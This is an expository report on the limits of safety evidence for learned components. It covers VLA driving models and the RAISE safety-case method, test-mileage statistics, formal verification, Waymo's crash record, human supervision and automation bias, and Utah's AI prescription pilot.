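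Guan and colleagues point out that many recent end-to-end models still produce intermediate results, so the designs differ less than their names suggest. One influential model, UniAD, detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts movement, but its developers organised these tasks around the final plan. Engineers can check the intermediate results, which recovers some of what they lost with the end-to-end design. But a correct box around a pedestrian doesn't prove that the plan takes the pedestrian into account, because other information also reaches the planner inside the network. Meeting a requirement on the box is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was in SMIRK, where the braking software had no other source of information about pedestrians.

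### Adding language

A vision-language-action (VLA) model goes further by accepting instructions in ordinary language. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that most of these models share. A visual encoder converts camera images into numbers, a large language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movements. Most VLA models learn from demonstrations by minimising this loss:

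*L*(*θ*) = −E[ Σₜ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *l*) ]

Here *l* is the instruction, *o*₁…*o*ₜ are the observations up to step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the demonstrator's action at that step. The model, with parameters *θ*, assigns that action the probability *π*. The sum covers every step of a demonstration, and E is the average over all demonstrations. Training makes the demonstrators' actions more probable.

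The formula has no term for collisions or injuries. If the model gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.1, the loss increases by about 2.3, whether the likely mistake would scrape a kerb or hit a child. The model has to learn safe behaviour from the demonstrations, unless developers add safety constraints or further training.

The language model adds abilities that nobody specified for driving. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that developers discover such a model's capabilities after training. Traditional safety cases assume that developers define them beforehand. For example, a model that can read road signs might also respond to the words on an advertisement, and a hazard analysis done before training might miss this. The paper is about AI systems in general, and its case study is a tool for evaluating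 government tenders, but the argument applies to a VLA model because it contains a language model of this kind.

Passengers can also give dangerous instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it. Instructions to overtake, speed up or turn can be just as dangerous. Conventional driving software avoids this hazard by giving passengers only a few choices, such as the destination.

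### A safety case for SimLingo

Yu and colleagues developed RAISE, a method for arguing that a car handles instructions safely, and applied it to a VLA model named SimLingo. The model drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it first writes a short commentary on what it will do and why, and then predicts an action based on that commentary (*SimLingo*, 2025). Engineers can monitor the commentary, though it may not reveal everything that influenced the action.

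RAISE begins with a conventional hazard analysis. Yu and colleagues listed five functions, such as processing camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing. They worked out what would happen if each function failed in each situation, rated the severity, likelihood and controllability of the result, and set safety goals for the most serious hazards. They then added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction.

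The results feed into two reusable argument templates, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Engineers fill in the details for their own system, divide each claim into smaller claims about particular situations, and keep dividing until they can attach evidence to each one. For SimLingo, the top-level claim is that the model is safe enough to use. The argument's stated context is that the model runs in CARLA, uses a camera as its sensor, and shares the road with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

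Those conditions limit what the evidence can show. Real pedestrians make eye contact, wave cars on and learn what automated cars will do, rather than moving randomly. Real cameras get dirty, and real passengers mumble, joke and change their minds. Even perfect results in CARLA would not establish how often the model would accept a dangerous instruction on a public road. One reason Yu and colleagues give for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator's scoring system, which have no direct equivalent on a road.

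SimLingo's instruction test, called "Action Dreaming", measures how well the model connects words to movements. Researchers told the model to change speed, change lanes or drive towards particular objects, and it predicted the matching action without carrying it out. A high score doesn't show that the model is safe, because it could follow dangerous instructions as accurately as safe ones.

Whether an instruction is safe also depends on the scene. "Overtake now" is reasonable on an empty road but could be fatal when a lorry is approaching, so the car can only assess the instruction if it has detected the lorry. Checking instructions therefore relies on the same perception system that may already be failing.

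Refusing an instruction can be dangerous too. A passenger who shouts "stop" may have seen a child the camera missed. One of RAISE's goals is to accept safe instructions, but Yu and colleagues leave safe events out of the risk assessment because they consider such events non-hazardous. A wrongly refused "stop" could therefore go without a severity rating in that part of the analysis.

Yu and colleagues present RAISE as an initial approach and leave ambiguous and malicious instructions for future work. The case study shows that engineers can use the method, but it is a weak test of whether the method would find a different model's hazards, because the templates were developed partly from SimLingo. It is mainly useful for making missing evidence easier to see. For example, an auditor can read the claim about rejecting instructions at a junction and ask what supports it outside the simulator.

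### Could a more capable model be safer?

A wide-ranging model might handle rare situations better than a narrow system with a clearer specification. If a model were trained on enough human driving, its training data would include many people crossing away from crosswalks and many drivers slowing down for them, so the model might not need the rule that Uber's engineers never wrote. Li and colleagues report that VLA models in robotics can adapt to new objects and do some basic common-sense reasoning about the physical world. A car with similar abilities might recognise a mattress sliding off a roof rack as a danger even if no engineer had listed it.

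This is a strong argument against judging safety by how neat the specification is, but it is much harder to turn into evidence. Guan and colleagues warn that progress in model design is difficult to interpret unless researchers test the models on the same benchmarks. They also consider a close match between a model's planned path and a recorded human one to be weak evidence of safety. A car could stay within half a metre of the human path on average and still hit a cyclist. They favour tests in which the model's actions affect what happens next, along with tests built around rare situations.

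A more capable system also meets more rare situations, because it drives in more places. Suppose a lane-keeping system meets 10 rare situations per million miles and mishandles one in ten, while a city-driving system meets 200 and mishandles one in a hundred. The city system is a tenth as likely to mishandle each situation, but it fails twice per million miles, while the lane-keeping system fails once. For a company deciding whether to deploy the city system, the fairer comparison is with human drivers on the same streets, who would meet the same 200 situations.

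## How much can testing and proof show about a learned component?

A self-driving car is safer than human drivers if it causes harm less often. Engineers can estimate the human rate from a long driving record, but for a new car they have only tests, during which its rarest and worst failures may never occur. They can still draw conclusions from a test without failures if it is long enough.

### How long a failure-free test must be

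Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a collision in every kilometre, whatever happened in the kilometres before. The probability that it drives *n* kilometres without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. When *pn* is 3, this probability is about 5%. A car with that collision rate would therefore rarely finish the test without a collision, so a clean finish is good evidence that the true rate is lower. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is at most *p*, engineers need a failure-free distance of:

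*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence this is about 3/*p*, and at 99% about 4.6/*p*. The 95% means that a car worse than the limit would pass the test no more than 5% of the time, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. The same rule works for hours of flight or single demands on a safety function.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
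| At most one collision every 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km |
| At most 10 fatal crashes per billion miles | 300 million miles |
| At most 1 fatal crash per billion miles | 3 billion miles |
| At most one catastrophic aircraft failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles, so the second row is roughly the test for matching human drivers. They doubt that the public would accept driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, argued that even a tenfold improvement would fall far short, because driverless cars would still cause 320 deaths a year in Germany, which would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible. Demonstrating a hundredfold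 improvement would take 30 billion miles of testing.

The aviation limit comes from a rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected during the combined operating life of all aircraft of one type, about 100 million to a billion flights. Even 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries to complete the test.

A car that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true collision rate is half the limit, it will average 1.5 collisions over the required distance, with only a 22% chance of having none. To have a 74% chance of passing, its rate must be about a tenth of the limit.

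If the car has one collision, the test can continue but must be longer. Engineers then need a distance over which a car at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of having fewer than two collisions. If *x* is the average number of collisions such a car would have over that distance, they need e⁻ˣ(1 + *x*) = 0.05, which gives *x* ≈ 4.7.

| Failures during the test | Exposure needed at 95% confidence | For one collision every 3.85 million km |
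|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | 11.5 million km |
| 1 | 4.7/*p* | 18.3 million km |
| 2 | 6.3/*p* | 24.2 million km |
| 3 | 7.8/*p* | 29.9 million km |

Engineers have to decide before the test how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan to stop at 3/*p* if there has been no collision, and otherwise continue to 4.7/*p* and allow one. A car whose collision rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

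### Conditions behind the arithmetic

The rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, that someone can tell correctly when the system has failed, and that neither the system nor its surroundings change.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, express the need for a fair sample in their definition of a network's error rate:

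*G* = Σ *O*(*x*) · [*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

The sum covers every possible input *x*. The bracket is 1 if the network's output *N*(*x*) differs from the correct answer *f*(*x*), and 0 if they match. *O*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x* in use, and engineers call the distribution *O* the operational profile. This error rate is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

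A network therefore has no single error rate, because the rate depends on the conditions in which people use it. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured miss rate will be 1.4%. For a taxi service with 40% of its pedestrian encounters at night, the true rate will be 2.6%.

Mistakes in judging failures can be just as misleading. Suppose a set of test images contains 10,000 pedestrians, and the people labelling them overlook 100, mostly figures in deep shadow. The detector misses 50 of the 9,900 labelled pedestrians, so its measured miss rate is about 0.5%. If it also misses 60 of the 100 overlooked pedestrians, its true miss rate is 1.1%. The errors coincide because the same figures are hard for both people and the detector to detect.

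The assumption that the system stays the same can fail even if nobody changes the software. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the gradual buildup of internal data as one cause. A program that slows down after three weeks without a restart would pass any number of ten-hour tests. New kinds of vehicle on the road also break the assumption, and so does any software update.

For ordinary software, engineers can also measure how much of the code these tests run. Researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks by counting how many artificial neurons the test inputs activate. Bensalem and colleagues warn that such counts may be unrelated to safety because a neuron, unlike a program statement, has no clear meaning. A test set could activate every neuron in a pedestrian detector without including a person in a wheelchair.

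### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft makers examine the design in enough detail to be confident that it contains few or no faults. They use testing to add to that confidence, but they do not test for 342,000 years.

Without such an examination, a test without failures supports only a modest prediction. If engineers consider every failure rate equally plausible before testing, *n* hours without a failure give a probability of *n*/(*n* + *m*) that the next *m* hours will also be failure-free. This probability is 50% for another *n* hours and 9% for another 10*n* hours.

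Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include what engineers already know. Suppose their examination justifies 95% confidence that the software has no faults. For the remaining 5%, the method assumes the worst failure rate *q* that is compatible with the prediction they want to make. After *n* hours without a failure, the probability of another *m* such hours is:

(0.95 + 0.05e^(−*q*(*n*+*m*))) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−*qn*))

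If *q* were very high, the software would probably have failed during the test, and if *q* were very low, it would probably not fail in the next *m* hours. The worst value lies in between, and even at that value, the probability of no failure in the next *m* hours is about 96% for *m* = 10*n*. This is the tenfold gain that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which *n* hours of testing support a prediction for the next 10*n*.

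Most of that 96% comes from the examination, though. Even without testing, 95% confidence that the software has no faults means at least a 95% chance that it will never fail. The argument therefore depends on how well the initial 95% is justified.

Engineers rarely have such reasons for a learned component. SMIRK's detector, together with its filter for unfamiliar images, missed 3.2% of nearby pedestrians, so the probability that it has no faults is zero. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect model exists for any real-world application, because failures are easy to find. If the 0.95 in the formula becomes 0, the guaranteed probability of further failure-free operation also falls to zero. Engineers could instead start from confidence that the failure rate is below some small limit, but they would need evidence for that limit, and most of the evidence for a large network comes from testing.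 Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to put their confidence in simpler components that guard the learned one.

If the initial confidence is justified, engineers can extend it in stages, a method known as bootstrapping. All copies of a system together may eventually need to run for a billion hours, but only a few copies will be in service in the first year. The manufacturer might need confidence in 100,000 hours of operation for that year, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a prediction for the next million. Starting from the 10,000 hours of testing, five of these tenfold steps reach a billion hours.

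Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, because the public is then taking part in the test. He accepts the method when there are good prior reasons for confidence, but notes that early users still face a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face a greater risk, but consider it ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage and experience then lowers the estimate.

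Their reply works for a flight computer that engineers have examined in detail. It is weaker for a car that depends on a large neural network, because engineers lack evidence that the first year's risk is tolerable. The reply also concerns the estimated risk to users, who can choose whether to ride, whereas pedestrians on a test route have not chosen to take the risk.

Bootstrapping also assumes that no failure occurs. A single failure proves that the software has a fault, and so removes the confidence that made the shorter test possible. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical", which looks too pessimistic if only the increase from 3/*p* to 4.7/*p* is considered. They also cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps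 operating. This is a reason to report and investigate every failure, though it doesn't restore the original claim.

### How a 99.5% score can miss a 98% target

Doubts about the data can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose a learned component has a target recall (the share of real objects it finds) of 98%. It fails 200 of 40,000 tests, so its measured recall is 99.5%. The 95% margin of sampling error is only 0.07 percentage points, so the component seems to pass easily, but that margin doesn't account for wrong labels or unrepresentative sampling.

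Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) evaluate safety requirements for learned components with Subjective Logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain evidence. Subjective Logic divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate them from *r* successes and *s* failures:

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

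The 2 has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which is the correction BMW's engineers made to their sensor tests. For 40,000 tests, the uncertainty is 0.00005. To account for doubts about the evidence, engineers multiply belief and disbelief by how much they trust it, and add the amount removed to the uncertainty. The estimated recall is then the belief plus half the uncertainty.

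If engineers set their trust in the labels and the sampling at 98.5%, the estimated recall falls to 0.985 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.9876, or 98.76%. The uncertainty rises to about 0.015, the same as after only about 130 fully trusted tests. The lower end of the 95% range falls to roughly 96%, so the tests no longer show that the component meets the 98% target, even though nobody has found another failure. Another 40,000 tests of the same quality would barely change this result, but checking the labels could improve it a lot.

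The adjusted figure is easy to over-interpret. Adding half of the uncertainty treats doubtful evidence like a coin toss. If engineers instead assumed that a typical detector finds 90% of objects, the same doubts would lower the estimate only to 99.4%. The 98.5% is also a judgement. But a cruder check supports the same conclusion. If 1.5% of the 40,000 tests concealed a failure, there would be 800 failures instead of 200, and recall would be exactly 98%, with no margin left.

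Herd and Burton tried the method on a network that recognises German traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. With so few signs, the 95% range ran from 95.6% to 99.1%. They then discounted the result for imperfect calibration, a slight mismatch between the network's stated confidence and its accuracy. This lowered the bottom of the range to 94%, which is the highest recall they recommend assuming. They also calculated that gaps in the test data would lower the bottom of the range to 91% if the data covered 99% of the relevant combinations of conditions, and to 70% if the data covered 90%.

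The discount for coverage makes sense, because the network may behave differently in conditions nobody has tested. The discount for calibration is harder to defend, since the number of missed signs does not depend on the network's confidence scores. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether such ranges match the real statistical uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the approach to a detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, and again adds uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset.

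Even with a trustworthy recall figure, engineers need to measure how misses cluster over time before they can estimate a collision rate. Suppose a detector meets a 98% recall target, missing 2% of pedestrians per image, and the car hits someone only if the detector misses them in ten images in a row. This would happen about once in 10¹⁷ encounters if the misses were independent, but once in 50 if the detector always missed the same people.

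### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Testing can only sample that set.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, and the network calculates:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*), *h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b*), score = 2*h*₁ − 0.5*h*₂

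A positive score means "pedestrian", and the score here is 0.45. An engineer wants to prove that the answer stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 0.05. Within those limits, *h*₁ is at least 0.4 and *h*₂ is at most 1.2, so the score is at least 0.2 and the answer stays "pedestrian" for all of the infinitely many images in that range.

For changes of up to 0.1, the same method gives a minimum score of −0.05, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The lowest score any image can reach is 0.05. The method gives a lower figure because it combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, and no single image produces both. For changes of up to 0.12, the property is false, because an image with *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0.42 has a score of −0.03.

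More exact methods avoid the loose estimate by treating the zero and positive cases of each "max" separately. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Verification software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work still tends to grow very quickly with the size of the network.

In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues found that verification methods were limited either in the number of neurons they could handle or in the number of input values that could change. Modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. The National Academies found similar limits in 2025. Existing methods could prove that certain small changes to an image would not alter the output, but they covered only very restricted kinds of change and did not scale to large, deep networks. Verifying these networks therefore had to rely on testing.

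Another obstacle is that the property to be proved is often false, which faster verification software would not change. The National Academies found that the accuracy of the best networks on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for small deliberate changes to images, had not risen much above 70%. No proof of correctness under such changes is possible for the remaining images, because the network gives wrong answers on them.

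The hardest problem is stating the property that matters. An engineer would like to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one in the image. The proof requires a mathematical definition of "there is a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, covering people who are wearing raincoats, carrying ladders or half hidden by a van. If the engineer could write that definition, they could program the detector directly instead of training it.

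Researchers avoid the problem by taking an image that a person has labelled and proving that small changes to it do not alter the network's answer. The proof depends on that label and covers only images very close to the original. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels may change by far more than the proof allows. Researchers can't simply allow larger changes, because a distant pedestrian may occupy only 10 by 4 pixels. A limit loose enough to cover a step by someone nearby could also cover an image with the distant pedestrian erased, and the network should give a different answer for that image.

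Formal methods are more useful where the inputs have a physical meaning. For example, an engineer can specify that braking software must brake whenever the reported distance and speed imply a collision within four seconds, and can prove that it does. But the proof does not show that the reported distance is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about automated reasoning in general, which can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that the premises are true. In a car with learned perception, the premise most likely to be false is that the software has detected everyone on the road.

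### Simulated and real driving

Simulation makes it easier to reach the distances that the testing rule requires, because a company can simulate millions of kilometres overnight. It can also test how the car responds to a child running into the road without endangering anyone. The rule still applies to simulated driving, but the conclusion is only about the simulated car in the simulated world.

Differences between simulation and reality can matter more than the number of kilometres simulated. Suppose a simulator reproduces 99.9% of driving conditions perfectly but leaves out the other 0.1%, the glare of headlights on wet roads. If the real car has a collision every 1,000 km in that glare, it will have one every million kilometres overall. It will miss the target of one per 3.85 million km even if it never has a collision in simulation, and more simulated driving will not reveal the problem.

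The National Academies describe a related problem with training on simulated images, which developers often use for rare and dangerous situations because they can't collect enough real ones. A network trained on simulated images may perform worse on real images. If the same simulator supplies the test images, as it did for SMIRK, the test can't detect this drop in performance.

Engineers can check a simulator by repeating real tests in it and comparing the results. If 300 paired tests produce no disagreement about whether the car stops in time, engineers can be 95% confident that the two disagree in at most 1% of such cases. That is useful for comparing two braking designs but far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a million, because the possible error in the simulator is 10,000 times larger than the claimed rate. Comparing measurements, such as the distance at which the camera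 first detects a pedestrian, gives more information per test than comparing only whether the car stopped.

The behaviour of other road users is harder to simulate than the physics of braking. In some tests built from recorded traffic, the simulated car can move freely while all other road users follow their recorded paths. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If the car cuts into a gap in the recorded traffic, the test cannot show how other drivers would have reacted.

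Some newer simulators are learned networks called world models, which predict how a scene will develop, including how other people will respond to the car. Guan and colleagues distinguish between generating a realistic scene and choosing a safe path through it, and they list validating world models as an open problem. A world model trained on the same recordings as the driving software might lack the same rare events. The software would then seem safe because the simulator never produced the situations that the software handles badly.

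### What Waymo's record can support

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven far enough on public roads to test some claims directly. They covered about 271 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compared the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published reductions in crashes.

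| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Reduction | Approximate number for human drivers | Approximate number for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 357 | 82% | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | 58 | 3 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these differences. Even the figure for serious crashes, which rests on about three events, has a 95% range of roughly 85% to 99% fewer than human drivers. These figures come from Waymo, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles.

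The comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends on how completely each reports its crashes. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report even minor crashes. If the human figures include only crashes known to the police, correcting for this would raise Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 88%. If they already account for unreported crashes, they need no correction.

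The record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's service had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had in those areas during that period. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. At 10 fatal crashes per billion miles, human drivers would have about three in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in none, we could conclude from the testing rule only that their rate was below 11 per billion miles, about the American average, with 95% confidence. To show a tenfold improvement, Waymo would need 3 billion miles without a fatal crash. It had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March (Quartz, 2026), so it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, reaching 3 billion would take almost 14 more years, although a growing fleet would shorten this.

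The national average is also a poor benchmark for these cars, because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo compares its injury figures with human crashes on surface streets, which is fairer but limits the conclusion to those streets. Quartz reports that analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. A company could not use the record to argue that the same software would be safe in a snowstorm or on an unmapped mountain road.

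The total can also hide differences between cities. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix, which contributes a third of Waymo's miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall result. Waymo's cars have driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. If the average human rate across all five areas applied there, human drivers would have about two serious crashes over that distance, with a 16% chance of none. Having no serious crashes in Atlanta would therefore be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there.

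All these figures describe a complete service, including Waymo's sensors, maps, maintenance and choice of routes. They do not give a failure rate for any of its learned components. If another manufacturer fitted the same pedestrian detector to a lorry with fewer sensors and a longer stopping distance, mistakes that were harmless in Waymo's cars could become fatal, and the manufacturer would need new evidence.

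## Can a human supervisor make up for what was not verified?

When testing and proof can't show that a learned component is safe enough, its makers often rely on a person to catch the remaining errors. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe two versions of this approach. In one, a person watches the machine and steps in when necessary, like the operator of Uber's test car. In the other, a person decides whether to act on the machine's recommendation, like a doctor reading an AI-assisted scan.

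Both versions assume that the supervisor notices the error in time, understands what is wrong, has the authority and means to act, and acts better than the machine would have. If each of these four conditions has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the supervisor corrects only about 66% of errors. Kroll and Berzins write that supervisors are often ineffective in practice because they misread what the machine is doing, come to depend on it, tire of watching it, and lose skills they no longer use. Kroll and Berzins consider these problems manageable, but only if designers understand how they arise in each type of system.

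### Time to take over

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it. BMW's traffic-jam system lets the driver look away at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, the car travels 167 metres if the driver needs ten seconds to look up, make sense of the traffic and take control. If a danger develops within those ten seconds, the car has to handle it by itself.

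A driver who watches the road continuously can respond faster, but has to judge whether the car is going to act. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian. To stop in time, it would have to start braking 32 metres away if it brakes gently (3 m/s²), or 14 metres away if it brakes fully (7 m/s²). A driver who expects the car to brake gently, and sees at 32 metres that it hasn't, has 1.3 seconds to start braking fully. Someone driving manually would have started slowing down earlier.

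A warning gives the driver more time, but only if the car detects that it is in difficulty. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it cannot warn the driver about that pedestrian.

Supervisors can also recognise a problem but be unable to correct it. The 737 MAX pilots were allowed to override MCAS but found it extremely difficult, and a driver can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking.

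### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the parts of a task they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice at ordinary control but has to perform well in the most difficult situations.

According to Bainbridge, an operator who takes over needs manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. In studies she cites, experienced operators moved an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, while inexperienced operators kept overshooting the target. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only monitored a machine for years may perform like a beginner.

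This problem gets worse as the machine improves. If a car needs the driver to intervene once every 100 hours, someone who drives an hour a day will intervene about every three months. If it needs help only once every 10,000 hours, the same driver will go about 27 years between interventions. Almost everything the driver experiences suggests that watching the road is unnecessary.

A more reliable machine can make the whole system less safe. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error once every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, but the supervisor pays less attention and catches only half of the errors. Now one gets through every 2,000 hours, five times as often as before. If the supervisor had caught only 90% of errors at first, the same change would have halved the rate of uncaught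 errors. Engineers therefore need to know how often supervisors catch errors, both before and after an improvement.

*The Missing Variable* proposes adding the supervisor to the risk calculation through a factor for how well the AI, its operators and their organisation work together. The factor ranges from just above 0 to 2, and values above 1 mean that poor cooperation increases the risk. The proposal does not yet include measured values. The upper limit also looks too low if the factor multiplies the risk, because a supervisor whose catch rate falls from 99% to 50% lets through 50 times as many errors.

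### Automation bias in reading scans

Doctors reading scans usually have more time than drivers, but they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because it is usually right.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Before rating each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

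| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The comparison between correct and wrong suggestions is strong because the same people rated scans with each, but the percentages may not apply to ordinary practice. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 30% of the last 40 were wrong, so a clinic would be unlikely to keep using a product that inaccurate.

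Rarer errors could make people less vigilant. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern that, when AI sorts scans by risk, the changed share of cancers on a reading list may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for flagging one. By analogy, a radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion in a thousand may need stronger evidence to overrule the AI than one who sees 12 in 40. This is plausible, but the mammogram experiment did not test it.

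Warnings and explanations do not reliably stop people from following an AI system's wrong advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. Supervision may therefore be weakest for the most capable systems, such as those that propose treatments.

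### Does the supervisor do better than the machine?

A supervisor can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions but gave a wrong rating after 17.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, their review would improve accuracy only if more than 28% of the suggestions were wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51%. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, although a rating that is off by one category may not affect the patient's care.

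*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. This suggests that a physician who overruled the model on such cases would often have made the answer worse, although the physicians in the trial were not asked to supervise the model. Models have improved greatly since then.

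Written cases favour the model because they contain all the relevant facts. In a clinic, a physician can examine the patient or notice that the answers on a form don't make sense. A supervisor is most useful when they have information that the model lacks.

### One supervisor, many cars

A driverless taxi company saves little on labour if every car needs its own supervisor, so it has a reason to assign several cars to each remote worker. A worker who watched 20 cars in turn would see each one for three seconds a minute. In practice, the worker has to wait for an alert from a car, so the car has to detect its own problem. The worker then has to understand an unfamiliar scene from camera images, possibly over a delayed connection.

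Suppose each of the 20 cars sends a request for help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute to handle. The worker is busy for ten minutes an hour, so about one request in six will arrive while another is in progress. This assumes the requests are independent, but a power cut that turns off traffic lights could cause many cars to send requests at once.

Remote workers can help a car that has stopped safely behind a broken-down van and can't determine whether it may cross a solid line, but they can't make up for unverified behaviour in the last two seconds before a collision.

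### Utah's AI-issued acne prescriptions

Some regulators reduce supervision gradually as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the three stages of oversight:

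| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) instead reports weekly samples in the third stage, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes monthly ones. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

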